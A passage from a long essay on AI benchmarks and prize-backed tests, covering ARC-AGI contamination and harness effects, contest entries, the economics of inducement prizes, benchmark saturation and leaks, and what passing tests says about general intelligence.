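Keeping the test puzzles secret stops a model from memorising the answers, but a developer can still train the model on millions of similar puzzles. By late 2025 the foundation believed that something like this was happening.

Its best evidence came from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The foundation sent the model grids of numbers in a prompt that didn't mention ARC-AGI or colours. But in its reasoning the model wrote "Target is Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which match the colours used for those numbers in ARC puzzles. Even a model that knew the ten colours but guessed which number went with each would get both right only about once in 90 attempts.

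Gemini's training data almost certainly contained ARC puzzles. This isn't surprising, because the practice puzzles have been public since 2019. It doesn't prove that the model had seen any hidden ones. ARC Prize said it couldn't tell whether developers were preparing models for the test on purpose, or how much the preparation helped.

*ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could do it deliberately. A model invents ARC-style puzzles and tries to solve them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones. After enough rounds, a supposedly new puzzle will probably resemble one the model has practised. NVARC openly did something similar, training its winning entry partly on artificial puzzles. In terms of the card game, the model becomes the player who needed ten thousand hands rather than ten, and the final score doesn't show the difference.

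The foundation concludes more broadly that these models reason well only in areas their training has covered, whereas human reasoning doesn't depend on knowledge of the subject. The claim about humans is too strong, because people also find a logical problem easier when it concerns something familiar. But they can usually make a start on an unfamiliar puzzle without having practised thousands like it.

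### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released on 25 March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple video games. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours, and the player has at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the aim. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols, but the player has to discover this by trying things, work out what counts as winning, and plan how to win. The first level of each game is easy and serves as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

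The designers also tried to make practice less useful. Only 25 of the games are public, while 110 are hidden, and the hidden ones are harder and work mostly in different ways. The designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

A player's score depends on the number of moves, which is how the foundation chose to measure efficient learning. For each completed level it is

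level score = (human moves ÷ AI moves)²

with a cap slightly above the human level. "Human moves" is roughly the median for the people who completed that level on their first attempt. A model that needs 20 moves where people need 10 scores (10 ÷ 20)² = 25 per cent. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth a fifteenth of the total and the last is worth a third.

The foundation writes that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, but a typical person would not necessarily score 100 per cent. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers could keep a game if at least two testers finished it. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester would have scored 48 per cent on the public games.

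At the launch the best score by a leading model was 0.5 per cent, by Claude Opus 4.6. If every game had five levels, a model would get about that score by finishing the first level of four of the 55 test games at human speed and nothing else. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found no improvement in the next two models, which scored 0.43 and 0.18 per cent.

The scores then rose sharply. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.78 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on 9 July, 30.16 per cent for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, 99.95 per cent for GPT-6 on 2 September and 100 per cent for GPT-6.2 on 17 November. Part of this rise came from a change in how the foundation ran the test.

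### The harness effect

A *harness* is the software that gives a model its task, stores its notes and carries out its actions. The foundation's standard harness is deliberately basic and works the same way for every company's models. It carries forward the notes a model writes, but not its private reasoning, which is the text the model produces before it answers.

OpenAI investigated after GPT-5.6 Sol, the version of GPT-5.6 it had entered, did badly in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the poor result to two features of the harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a list of past moves and some brief comments. When the record of the game grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

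OpenAI then turned on two settings that it uses in ChatGPT. One retains the private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent while the model produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI argues that it trains its models to work with these settings and sells them that way, so a test without the settings is a poor measure of how the models perform in use.

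The foundation used the same harness for everyone because it wanted to compare models on equal terms and didn't want to credit a model for the ingenuity of the people who wrote its harness. Before the launch, it had hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, and then tried them on the others. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent in one game, but in another the model scored 0 with or without it. The foundation concluded that such harnesses contain strategies for particular games, and that good results with them may not carry over to new games.

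It is easy to get a high score on the public games. The foundation released a program that scores 100 per cent on them by replaying human moves. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more interesting method, in which a model has to write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens on screen and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35 per cent with this harness, compared with 13.3 per cent with the standard harness. Nothing in the method is specific to one game, but only a test on the hidden games could show how well it generalises.

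OpenAI's two settings aren't tailored to ARC-AGI-3 at all. Chollet accepted the difference in a reply reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark, but allowed general settings that any customer can use, provided that testers report the settings and the cost. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, the foundation tested it both with the standard harness and with an adapter that uses OpenAI's own way of managing memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on the hidden games:

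| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning hardly mattered with the adapter but mattered a great deal with the standard harness, where a little reasoning was worse than none. This may be because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in its visible notes, which the standard harness keeps.

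Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, notes that many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8, although Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the standard harness. Scores on the standard harness still rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent in eight weeks, so Constantin's headline is only half right. With retained reasoning and compaction, and both models at maximum effort, Sol got 38.3 per cent on the easier public games and Astra 98.6 on the hidden ones, which also suggests a large improvement.

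Which harness is fairer depends on what the test is for. A person playing one of these games remembers what they were thinking a move ago, so testing with the adapter is closer to the conditions human testers had. But the adapter keeps a record that the foundation can't read, and each company's adapter works differently. The choice of harness can also change the ranking. In Faisal's report, Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2 per cent to GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3, but GPT-6.2 Astra leads with adapters, at 100 per cent. The foundation now publishes both kinds of score.

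### Fewer moves, more money

With the adapter and maximum reasoning, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and on average about half as many. The foundation had expected people to keep needing fewer moves even after machines learned to finish the games. Astra's notes suggest that it was helped by a compact shorthand it invented for each game, in which an entry such as "extend 8 to 3; retract 10 to 2" recorded the next steps of a plan.

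Astra learned the games more efficiently than people by the foundation's chosen measure, but it cost roughly twenty times as much as a person who finished a game. The 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while the human testers earned around $13 for each game they attempted and another $5 if they finished it. The scoring also doesn't count how long a model reasons between moves or how much it practised during training. Leaving out training matters most for Chollet's definition, because a model that had trained on thousands of similar games could look like a fast learner when it was mostly using skills it already had.

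### What the 2026 contestants built

ARC-AGI-3 had its own contest in 2026, under the same offline rules. Tufa Labs, a research company, won with 72.56 per cent, and Chen came second. The table compares the best contest scores with the best scores ARC Prize lists for any model.

| Version | Released | Time for a person | Best contest score | Best listed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | About 30 seconds | 53.5% (2024) | 98.5% |
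| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | About 5 minutes | 91.25% (2026) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | About 8 minutes | 72.56% (2026) | 100%, with adapter |

The foundation tries to keep systems prepared specially for ARC off its leaderboard, but it rewards them in its contest. Contestants spent months designing harnesses for these games, and testing on a hidden set reduced the benefit without eliminating it. That preparation may explain how Tufa Labs, with a model small enough to run offline, scored higher than GPT-6 Astra did on the standard harness, though the two also played different sets of hidden games.

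ARC Prize (2026) describes an earlier version of the Tufa Labs entry, called The Duck, which won an interim prize in June. It used Qwen 3.6, a Chinese open model with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The harness turned the screen into data that the model could examine by writing short programs. The model ran some code, made a move, looked at the result and repeated the process, while the harness deleted the oldest messages to make room for new ones. Tufa Labs found that handmade tools made the model play worse. The improvements came from better models and letting the model see the screen as an image.

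Faisal doesn't explain how Chen's system solved the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, but *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a different system, which scored 87.22 per cent on the contest's public leaderboard. Several copies of a model work on a puzzle separately. Each writes a program that might turn the example inputs into the outputs, and tests it. A further step compares their solutions and revises the answer. For the invented puzzle above, one copy might try the rule about the top left corner, then try again when it fails on the second example.

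This resembles the brute-force search of 2020, except that a language model now suggests which programs to try. Frieder's model had 176 billion parameters, and much of the work was making it fit on four modest graphics processors. He removed parts of the network, stored most of the remaining numbers in three bits each, and retrained the smaller model to imitate the original. For ARC-AGI-3, the same model kept files of the rules it had confirmed and the ideas it had ruled out. That system scored 75.56 per cent on the public leaderboard.

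Some much smaller systems scored well below the top but are closer to what Chollet meant by efficiency. A model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69 per cent on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. Case and Danger (2026), in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, used no neural network. Their program looks for the shortest set of rules that reproduces the examples. It solved 13.33 per cent of a public set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in 30 seconds of computing each, for a small fraction of a cent. Combined with NVARC's winning 2025 entry, it scored 31.53 per cent on the contest leaderboard.

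### ARC-AGI-4

Chollet said in 2024 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can think of tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. By that standard, replacing a beaten test is part of the experiment, since each new version is another attempt to find such a task. The foundation didn't describe GPT-6 Astra as AGI, on the grounds that the ARC-AGI-3 games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

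The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that the new test will require a system to create new ideas instead of applying known ones, which the organizers call the "invention gap". In September the foundation had said it was looking for ways to test open-ended innovation and AI's ability to improve itself.

Such a test will be harder to score than the earlier ones. A grid puzzle has an answer and a game has a winning screen, so a computer can mark both. But a task doesn't require an idea that is new to everyone if its designers already know the answer. When they don't know it, someone or something has to judge whether the result is both new and valuable, as Boden's definition of creativity requires. A computer can check a new mathematical proof, but it can't as easily judge whether the idea behind it is valuable.

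## Why prize-backed tests are beaten

Prize money attracts contestants, but it explains few of the best-known victories over prize-backed tests. Companies that couldn't win the money, or didn't want it, achieved most of the recent victories with general-purpose models. Similar models also beat many tests that had no prize. Money has probably made more difference to the cheap, open systems that contestants build under a contest's rules.

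There are six common explanations for these victories. More than one can be true, but they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Money attracts effort | Bigger prizes bring more entrants, and entrants beat the test |
| Prestige attracts more effort than money | People compete for medals and records even when the cash wouldn't cover their costs |
| A prize needs a clear, checkable goal, which is also easy to optimise for | AI systems beat tests that a computer can mark sooner than tests that need human judges |
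| Sponsors choose goals just beyond current ability | Somebody wins the prizes for nearby goals quickly, whatever their size, and nobody wins the others |
| Repeated scoring and leaked answers inflate results | Scores drop when the same systems meet new tasks |
| General progress would have beaten the test anyway | Tests with and without prizes give way at about the same time, often to people who never entered |

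### What the money comes to per team

The ARC Prize's 2026 contests show how little a typical entrant can expect to earn. Faisal reports that 8,466 teams took part in the two contests and that the foundation awarded nearly $1 million, including prizes for papers. An equal share would have been about

$1,000,000 ÷ 8,466 ≈ $118

a team. Yi-Chia Chen alone received about $450,000, which leaves around $65 for each of the others. A team that put in a forty-hour week would have earned about $3 an hour on average, before paying for any computing. (Some teams probably entered both contests, which would make the true average a little higher.)

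A strong team would have judged its own chances rather than the average. With one chance in twenty of winning $450,000, its expected winnings were $22,500, enough to justify several weeks of work. But no more than twenty teams can each have one chance in twenty of winning the same prize. Most of the other eight thousand were too optimistic or entered for some other reason, such as learning, enjoyment or a line on a CV.

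In 2025, 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries to the contest, figures that ARC Prize called nearly identical to 2024's. In 2026, teams submitted 98,208 entries. The paper competition grew even faster, from 47 papers in 2024 and 90 in 2025, according to *ARC Prize 2025*, to 708 in 2026. These increases are a poor guide to the effect of ARC Prize's $2 million offer, because the 2026 figures cover two contests instead of one, and good free models and coding assistants had made a respectable entry much easier to build.

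Contestants sometimes spend far more together than the prize is worth. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2011), in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, cite the $10 million prize for private suborbital spaceflight that the X Prize Foundation awarded in 2004. The 26 competing teams spent more than $100 million in total, an average of about $4 million per team. For the prize money alone, spending $4 million makes sense only if a team has at least a 40 per cent chance of winning, and at most two teams could have had that chance.

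### Medals and cash at the farm shows

The three economists had a better way to separate money from prestige than looking at single prizes. From 1839, the Royal Agricultural Society of England held a show nearly every year and awarded cash and medals for new farm machinery. It announced each list of prizes a year ahead, then tested the machines in elaborate trials, often on working farms. Between 1839 and 1939, inventors entered 15,032 inventions and won 1,986 awards. Brunt and his co-authors sorted the machines into twelve categories and checked whether a category attracted more entrants in years when it had more or better prizes.

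Cash and medals both attracted entrants. Doubling the cash in a category was associated with about 7 per cent more entrants, and adding one medal with about 12 per cent more. On these estimates, the society would have had to roughly triple the cash to attract as many extra entrants as one medal did.

The estimate for a gold medal was much higher, at 53 per cent, but less certain. The society announced only 16 gold medals in the years studied, often in categories where it also offered cash. When one version of the analysis accounted for the cash, the effect shrank and could have been due to chance. It became clear again when the economists also accounted for the total number of entries the year before.

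The number of cash prizes mattered more than their value. Doubling the number while keeping the average value the same was associated with 23 per cent more entrants, and larger prizes were associated with slightly fewer. This fits with how small the sums were. The average cash prize was about a third of the price of a winning machine, and in 1848 manufacturers complained that even the winners didn't recover their costs.

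Winners could, however, advertise the society's approval to farmers, so a medal was worth money too, but the money came from customers instead of the sponsor. This makes it hard to treat prestige and profit as competing motives, in farm machinery or in AI.

More entrants need not mean more inventions, so the economists also counted patents. They found no reliable connection between prizes and patents over the whole century, but they did find one between 1856 and 1872, when the society rotated its prizes through three groups of machines on a fixed three-year cycle. These years give the fairest test, because the society couldn't steer its prizes towards whatever was already advancing quickly. In this period, an extra medal was associated with 8 per cent more patents in its category, and doubling the cash with less than 1 per cent more. Among patents valuable enough that their owners later paid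 £50 to renew them, an extra medal was associated with an 18 per cent increase, though this estimate weakened once the analysis included cash.

Brunt and colleagues acknowledge that some of this may not be new invention. Inventors may have patented more because they were about to show their machines to competitors, or may have held back a finished idea until its category came up for a prize. The economists checked whether inventors had simply moved from other kinds of machinery into the ones with prizes, and found no sign that they had.

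Inventors who never entered the shows also took out more patents in the categories with medals. Brunt and colleagues suggest that inventors learned from the prizes which problems were worth solving. If so, someone who beats a prize-backed AI test without competing for the prize may still have chosen the problem because of it.

### Prizes that the best competitors refuse

The older Royal Society of Arts at first refused to reward patented inventions, while the agricultural society accepted them. The refusal gave an inventor with a valuable machine good reason to take the patent and ignore the prize. Khan (2017), in *Prestige and Profit*, studied several thousand of the Royal Society of Arts' awards. A post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *18th century prizes really stimulate innovation* (2017), cited the research as a sign that patents may have been more effective.

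AI companies face a similar choice with the ARC Prize and the AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize, because a winner has to share its work. This leaves the money to people with less to lose by publishing, which may be what the sponsors want.

The companies still care about the scores. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 110 studies by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high ARC score, although its model wasn't eligible for the prize. When GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the third ARC test, OpenAI investigated and published its own, higher results for games that carried no prize money. Reputation is the most obvious motive, and a high score advertises the company, as a medal did for a maker of ploughs. A company may also learn something useful about its model, as OpenAI did about the settings it was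 using.

### A goal that a computer can check

A prize's sponsor has to decide in advance what counts as success. That makes the prize fair, but it also gives developers a fixed target. If a computer can mark the answers, a developer can have a system make thousands of attempts, keep the ones that score well and repeat the process without waiting for human judges.

Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI, a research organisation that builds benchmarks, saw how much this helps while developing a benchmark called MirrorCode. The AI receives the instructions for an existing program and a copy it can run, but not the code. It must then write a program that behaves identically. Because the target is so precise, a model can keep checking its progress and continue through far more text than it can hold in memory at once. Adamczewski guesses that one task models completed would take an experienced engineer several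 weeks without AI. He meant the benchmark to be very hard, but models solved many of its early tasks before he released it.

Programs can also check grid puzzles, chess games and proofs in Lean, but they can only partly check sonnets. The Duke students' program could check metre and rhyme but not meaning, and its poems made little sense. This supports the idea that AI masters the checkable parts of a task first. It is weaker evidence that tests with human judges last longer, because the Dartmouth contest ended too early to test today's language models.

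A clear goal also lets people raise the score without getting better at the task. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target.

Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, describe an example from Kaggle, the contest site where they work. Entrants in one competition had to find signs of extraterrestrial intelligence in radio telescope recordings, and the organizers had added artificial signals to some of them. The organizers had processed the files in order of whether they contained a signal, and forgot to reset the time stamps. Entrants soon found that they could predict the answer from a file's time stamp.

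A program that did this would have got an excellent score and been useless to an astronomer. Fixing the time stamps wouldn't have been enough, because the artificial signals also used slightly less precise numbers than the background noise, and a program could use that difference to tell the two kinds of recording apart. The score measured the ability to find faint signals only as long as nobody discovered an easier way to raise it. Competition made that discovery much more likely because thousands of people were looking for any advantage. Some of them may not have realised what their programs were using.

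### Goals within reach

If a sponsor picks an easy enough target, somebody will win quickly, and the sponsor may give the money too much credit. The driverless desert race and the Netflix prize may both be examples. In 1877 the agricultural society offered a gold medal for a machine that would bind sheaves of corn. After a field trial, the judges withheld the medal because no machine worked well enough. The next year they awarded it to the American manufacturer Cyrus McCormick for an improved version of a machine they had already seen. The medal probably didn't create that machine, though it may well have hurried the improvements.

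The same reasoning explains some of the failures, such as the Ing Prize for computer Go, whose goal was far beyond any program of its time.

However, it has become much harder to predict which goals are within reach. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* promised $700,000 to the first eligible program to score 100 per cent. A general-purpose model reached that score outside the contest in less than eight months, although the target had looked remote. Adamczewski made much the same misjudgement with MirrorCode. If test designers can't tell how far away a goal is, sponsors' careful choice of goals can explain only some of the quick victories.

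### Repeated scoring and leaked answers

A developer can also get a better score by taking the test several times and publishing only the best result. Suppose that ten versions of a model would each get 80 per cent of questions right in the long run. On a test with 400 questions, chance typically moves a score by

√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 400) = 0.02

or two percentage points. The highest of ten independent scores will on average be about three points above the true figure, so the developer can announce 83 per cent without having improved anything. The same version would probably drop back to about 80 on new questions. In practice the gain is usually smaller, because versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

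Kaggle's contests guard against this by scoring entries on one set of tasks during the contest and deciding the winner on another. A team that picks its luckiest entry gains nothing from that luck on the final set. This matters because teams in the 2026 ARC contests submitted almost twelve entries each. Because the two sets differ, a score on the public leaderboard, such as the 75.56 per cent that Frieder reports for ARC-AGI-3, isn't directly comparable with the 72.56 per cent that won the contest.

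This kind of inflation has done less damage than one might expect. Research on older image-recognition models and Kaggle contests found that, although thousands of teams had tuned their programs to the same public scores, the programs with the best public scores usually did best on new data too. Sculley and his co-authors were "deeply surprised" by this result.

Those findings come from programs that learned only from the data their makers gave them. A language model may have been trained on web pages that contain the test questions and answers, a problem called *contamination*. Sculley and colleagues report that every major language model they tested had learned the contents of Kaggle's standard test datasets in detail. A second round of questions from the same published dataset wouldn't reveal contamination.

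They propose treating a test as leaked as soon as anyone puts it online or sends its questions to a model over a network. By that rule, the hidden ARC tasks for commercial models leak the first time the foundation uses them, because it has to send them to a company's servers. The tasks that decide the contest don't leak this way, since contestants' programs run offline. The rule is deliberately cautious, because a company that receives a question might never store it or train on it.

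Their solution is to hold new contests all the time. If many teams attempt the same new tasks during the same few weeks, nobody can have trained on the answers, and everyone faces the same conditions. The drawback is that other researchers can't repeat the test later and trust the result, because the tasks are no longer new. The authors all work for a company that runs such contests, so they have an interest in the conclusion. Their own examples also show that contests can leak. In a contest on earthquake prediction, a few teams found a research paper that described the test data and used it to their advantage. The basic argument is still sound, because a model can't memorise questions that haven't been written yet.

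The same argument limits how much contamination can explain. AI systems have achieved seven of the twelve prize feats compared earlier, and only the Winograd result relied on questions that had been online for years. Deep Blue and AlphaGo had to respond to live opponents, and GPT-4.5 had to hold new conversations. The Olympiad problems were new, and nobody could have leaked a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Leaks and lucky submissions can raise a benchmark score, but they don't explain these victories.

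### Sixty benchmarks

The natural comparison is with tests that don't offer prizes. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic study of how benchmarks age. It covers 60 text-only benchmarks, drawn largely from the reports that companies publish about their models. Twenty-three researchers recorded details such as each benchmark's age, size, question format and authorship.

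Akhtar and Reuel (2026) call a benchmark saturated when its best models score so close together that chance could explain the differences, and their scores are near the highest that seems attainable. If the scores are close together but still far below that limit, the benchmark has only stagnated, and a better kind of model may separate them again. In slides for their study, they give the first ARC test as an example of stagnation that ended with a breakthrough.

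To measure saturation, they compare the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅) ÷ SE

saturation index = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error, the size of difference that chance would typically produce. If the top five models are tied, R is 0 and the index is 1. If the gap is twice the standard error, the index is about 0.02. The researchers count an index of 0.7 or more as high saturation. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 reached that level, and 14 of those scored at least 0.9.

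The count of 29 depends heavily on how the researchers estimate the role of chance. They use the square root of the number of questions in their calculation so that a few very large benchmarks won't distort the comparison. Suppose that the top model scores 90 per cent and the fifth 86 per cent on a benchmark with 400 questions. With the square root, 20, the standard error is about ten points and the index about 0.86, which counts as saturated. With all 400 questions, the standard error would be 2.3 points and the index about 0.05, which is far from saturated.

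When the researchers used the full number of questions, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but only 18 per cent stayed in the same band out of five. The study is therefore better evidence of how benchmarks rank by saturation than of what share are no longer useful. The formula also measures only how close the top scores are to each other. It uses the best score so far as the ceiling, so it can't by itself distinguish saturation from stagnation.

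Older benchmarks were somewhat more likely to be saturated: 54.5 per cent of those more than five years old were, compared with 42.9 per cent of those less than two years old, though this difference could be due to chance. In a statistical model that included many properties, age and the number of questions had the most consistent effects. The effect of the number of questions is partly built into the index, because more questions reduce the standard error, which lowers the index even if the scores don't change.

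The sample may also hide some of the effect of age. A benchmark taken from company reports had to appear in at least five of them, and the researchers left out any without reasonably current scores. If companies soon stopped reporting a benchmark because models beat it easily, it probably isn't among the 60.

Akhtar and colleagues found that benchmarks written by experts resisted saturation better than others of similar age, and they name ARC-AGI as one that had lasted. But crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average, and the researchers accept that they couldn't fully separate the effects of age and authorship. The best listed models have since passed 95 per cent on the first two ARC tests, so expert design may have delayed saturation without preventing it.

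The study's most surprising claim is that keeping the questions secret made no difference to saturation, but only four of its 60 benchmarks had private questions. If two of those four were saturated, the true rate for private benchmarks could be anywhere from about 7 to 93 per cent. This sample is too small to rule out a large benefit from secrecy. Secrecy also only prevents models from memorising the answers, so even a perfectly secure benchmark will saturate once several models can do the task.

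In the same study, multiple-choice benchmarks were no more saturated than those where the model has to write its own answers. This counts against a simple version of the idea that checkable goals are easy targets. But the open-ended benchmarks also had clear scoring rules, so a developer could optimise for those too.

This evidence can't show what effect a prize has, because the researchers didn't record which benchmarks had prizes. They also measured how close the top models' scores were at one moment, not how long models took to reach a set score. A sponsor pays when one system reaches the threshold, even if every other system is far behind, so a prize can be won on a benchmark that isn't saturated. Sponsors also tend to fund unusual tests, such as ones that people find easy and machines find hard. If tests with prizes lasted longer than other benchmarks, the reason could be their difficulty,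 and if they were beaten sooner, it could be the publicity.

A sponsor could separate these causes by writing twenty comparable tests, offering prizes for ten chosen at random, and seeing which tests AI systems beat first. The agricultural society's three-year rotation came closer to this experiment than anything an AI sponsor has done so far.

### Progress that would have come anyway

Without such an experiment, the best evidence is the timing. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, describes three jumps in general ability that each let models beat a group of benchmarks. One came around the time of GPT-4, another with models that reason at length before answering, and the latest when coding agents began to work well. Of the six explanations, only a rise in general ability would make models likely to beat so many unrelated tests at around the same time.

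Tests without prizes haven't lasted noticeably longer than recent ones with them. Burnham's example of a durable benchmark is GPQA, a set of science questions that specialists wrote and checked so carefully that experts in other fields struggle with them. It came out at the end of 2023, and he thinks models saturated it about two years later. The second ARC test, which offered hundreds of thousands of dollars in prizes, lasted sixteen months before a commercial model scored above 90 per cent. The two tests are very different, so the comparison can't show that the prize made no difference, but it gives no sign of a large one. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, a guide from Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, now lists fourteen tests as "legacy", including GPQA. Several have newer versions in the company's current ranking, as one would expect if the old ones had become too easy for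 models.

In three of the seven successful cases (Go, the Turing test and the Winograd schemas), the sponsor had stopped offering the money or running the contest before anybody achieved the feat, so the winners can't have been working for the prize. Among the seven, only the chess prize has gone to people who competed for it, and IBM had its own reasons to pay for Deep Blue. Chen won the grand prize for the second ARC test, which isn't among the seven, but a commercial model had passed the test's original 85 per cent threshold months earlier.

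The strongest reply is that prizes direct attention, as the farm medals seem to have done for inventors who never entered a show. Clay's list made seven problems more famous, and OpenAI set its model to work on all six that were still open. Without the prize, companies might have chosen other problems to show what their models could do. This would explain why AI solved these problems before others of similar difficulty, but not why the solutions came in 2026, when the list had been famous for twenty-six years.

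General progress is therefore the best explanation for when the leading models beat these tests, and prestige helps to explain why companies took them. Competition for money is a more plausible explanation for the results inside the contests. In one year the best score in the contest for the second ARC test rose from 24 to 91 per cent, on hardware that many universities could afford. In the contest for the third test, a program had nine hours on a single graphics processor. GPT-6 Astra's run with the standard harness cost about $26,000, according to ARC Prize, and scored lower, though on a different set of hidden games.

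Even there, the contestants depended on progress that the prize hadn't paid for. Frieder's system ran Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a general-purpose model that anyone can download, with OpenAI's software for coding agents. For the third test, the system learned only from its own notes, as a commercial model might, without retraining the model on the games it was playing. But Frieder also did a lot of work that few people would do without a contest. Besides compressing the model, he trained a second, faster one to draft its text, and prepared a version trained further on records of the system at work. He concluded that the high scores came from the combination of many such choices.

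Running the unmodified Qwen model on the same hidden tasks, with a basic harness and more powerful hardware, would show how much that work added. If it scored nearly as well, the contestants' main achievement would have been to make an existing ability work on weaker hardware. A much lower score would be good evidence that the contest had produced something that general progress alone had not yet produced.

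## What a pass shows about general intelligence

A machine that wins at chess or writes a good sonnet has shown that it can do that one thing. Its success is also evidence of general intelligence, the ability to cope with a wide range of problems including unfamiliar ones, only if a machine without that ability would be unlikely to do the same. People have often underestimated what such machines can do. A computer that could only play chess beat the world champion, and a program that cut up and rearranged old scores wrote a mazurka that professors of music took for Chopin's.

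### From people to machines

The reasoning behind most of these markers goes like this:

1. People who do the task well are generally intelligent.
2. So the task requires general intelligence.
3. So a machine that does the task has general intelligence.

What a task requires can't be inferred from what the people who do it are like. Good chess players and good poets are generally intelligent, but that doesn't show that chess or poetry requires general intelligence. If chess did require it, any machine that played chess well would have to have some.

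In people, different abilities occur together. Anyone who plays chess well can also recognise a chess piece, pick it up and talk about the game afterwards. Winning doesn't require these other abilities. IBM's Deep Blue had none of them, as the computer scientist Drew McDermott pointed out in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997).

People who can do the task have general intelligence, but the argument also needs the premise that nothing could do the task without it. Studying people can't establish this, because they all have general intelligence. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) finds the same gap in AI research. It criticises the habit of treating scores on fixed tasks as measurements of an underlying mental trait, which leads some researchers to conclude that a system that outscores people on a test must be their cognitive equal.

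The missing premise can still feel obvious. *Into the Deep Blue Yonder*, an essay about the 1997 match, says that a machine that could beat the best player who ever lived could hardly be "fundamentally stupid". IBM, which built the machine, took roughly that view of it.

### Chess

In 1957 Herbert Simon announced four forecasts he had made with Allen Newell, which Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think Learn and Create Arrived* (2020) reprints. They predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion unless the rules barred it, another would prove an important new theorem, and another would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. The fourth forecast was about theories in psychology.

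Newell, Simon and their colleague Cliff Shaw wrote in a 1958 paper on chess programs that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor".

They thought so because of how people play chess. A player faces far too many continuations to examine them all, so people look at a few promising ones and ignore the rest. Simon called this selectivity, and he helped design a program that imitated it. If selectivity had been the only practical way to play well, a champion program would have had to share an important part of human thought. But computers became fast enough to examine vast numbers of moves instead. In a 1996 New York Times story that The Spokesman-Review ran as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, Simon admitted that he hadn't expected machines to match people by brute force. He still called what Deep Blue did thinking,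 because it also recognised and discarded useless moves.

Simon didn't offer the forecasts as a test of humanlike intelligence, and wrote in an email that they "had nothing to do with the Turing Test" (Simon, 1998). But they show what is wrong with inferring general intelligence from a single feat. By the end of 1997, machines had arguably fulfilled the forecasts for chess, mathematics and music, thirty years late. Deep Blue had beaten the champion, and McDermott mentions that a computer at Argonne, an American national laboratory, had proved a new theorem the year before. David Cope's program Emmy had composed music that impressed many listeners, though according to the Computer History Museum the first three reviews of its album *Bach by Design* were negative. A person who had done all this would be a prodigy, but these were three separate programs, and none of them could have attempted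 another's task.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had made a bolder prediction in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He thought any program that could beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game by saying, "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." Ernest Davis, the computer scientist who later criticised ChatGPT's poems, writes in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that Deep Blue could only produce an extraordinarily good next move. It couldn't say what checkmate is, or that a bishop on a black square can never reach a white one.

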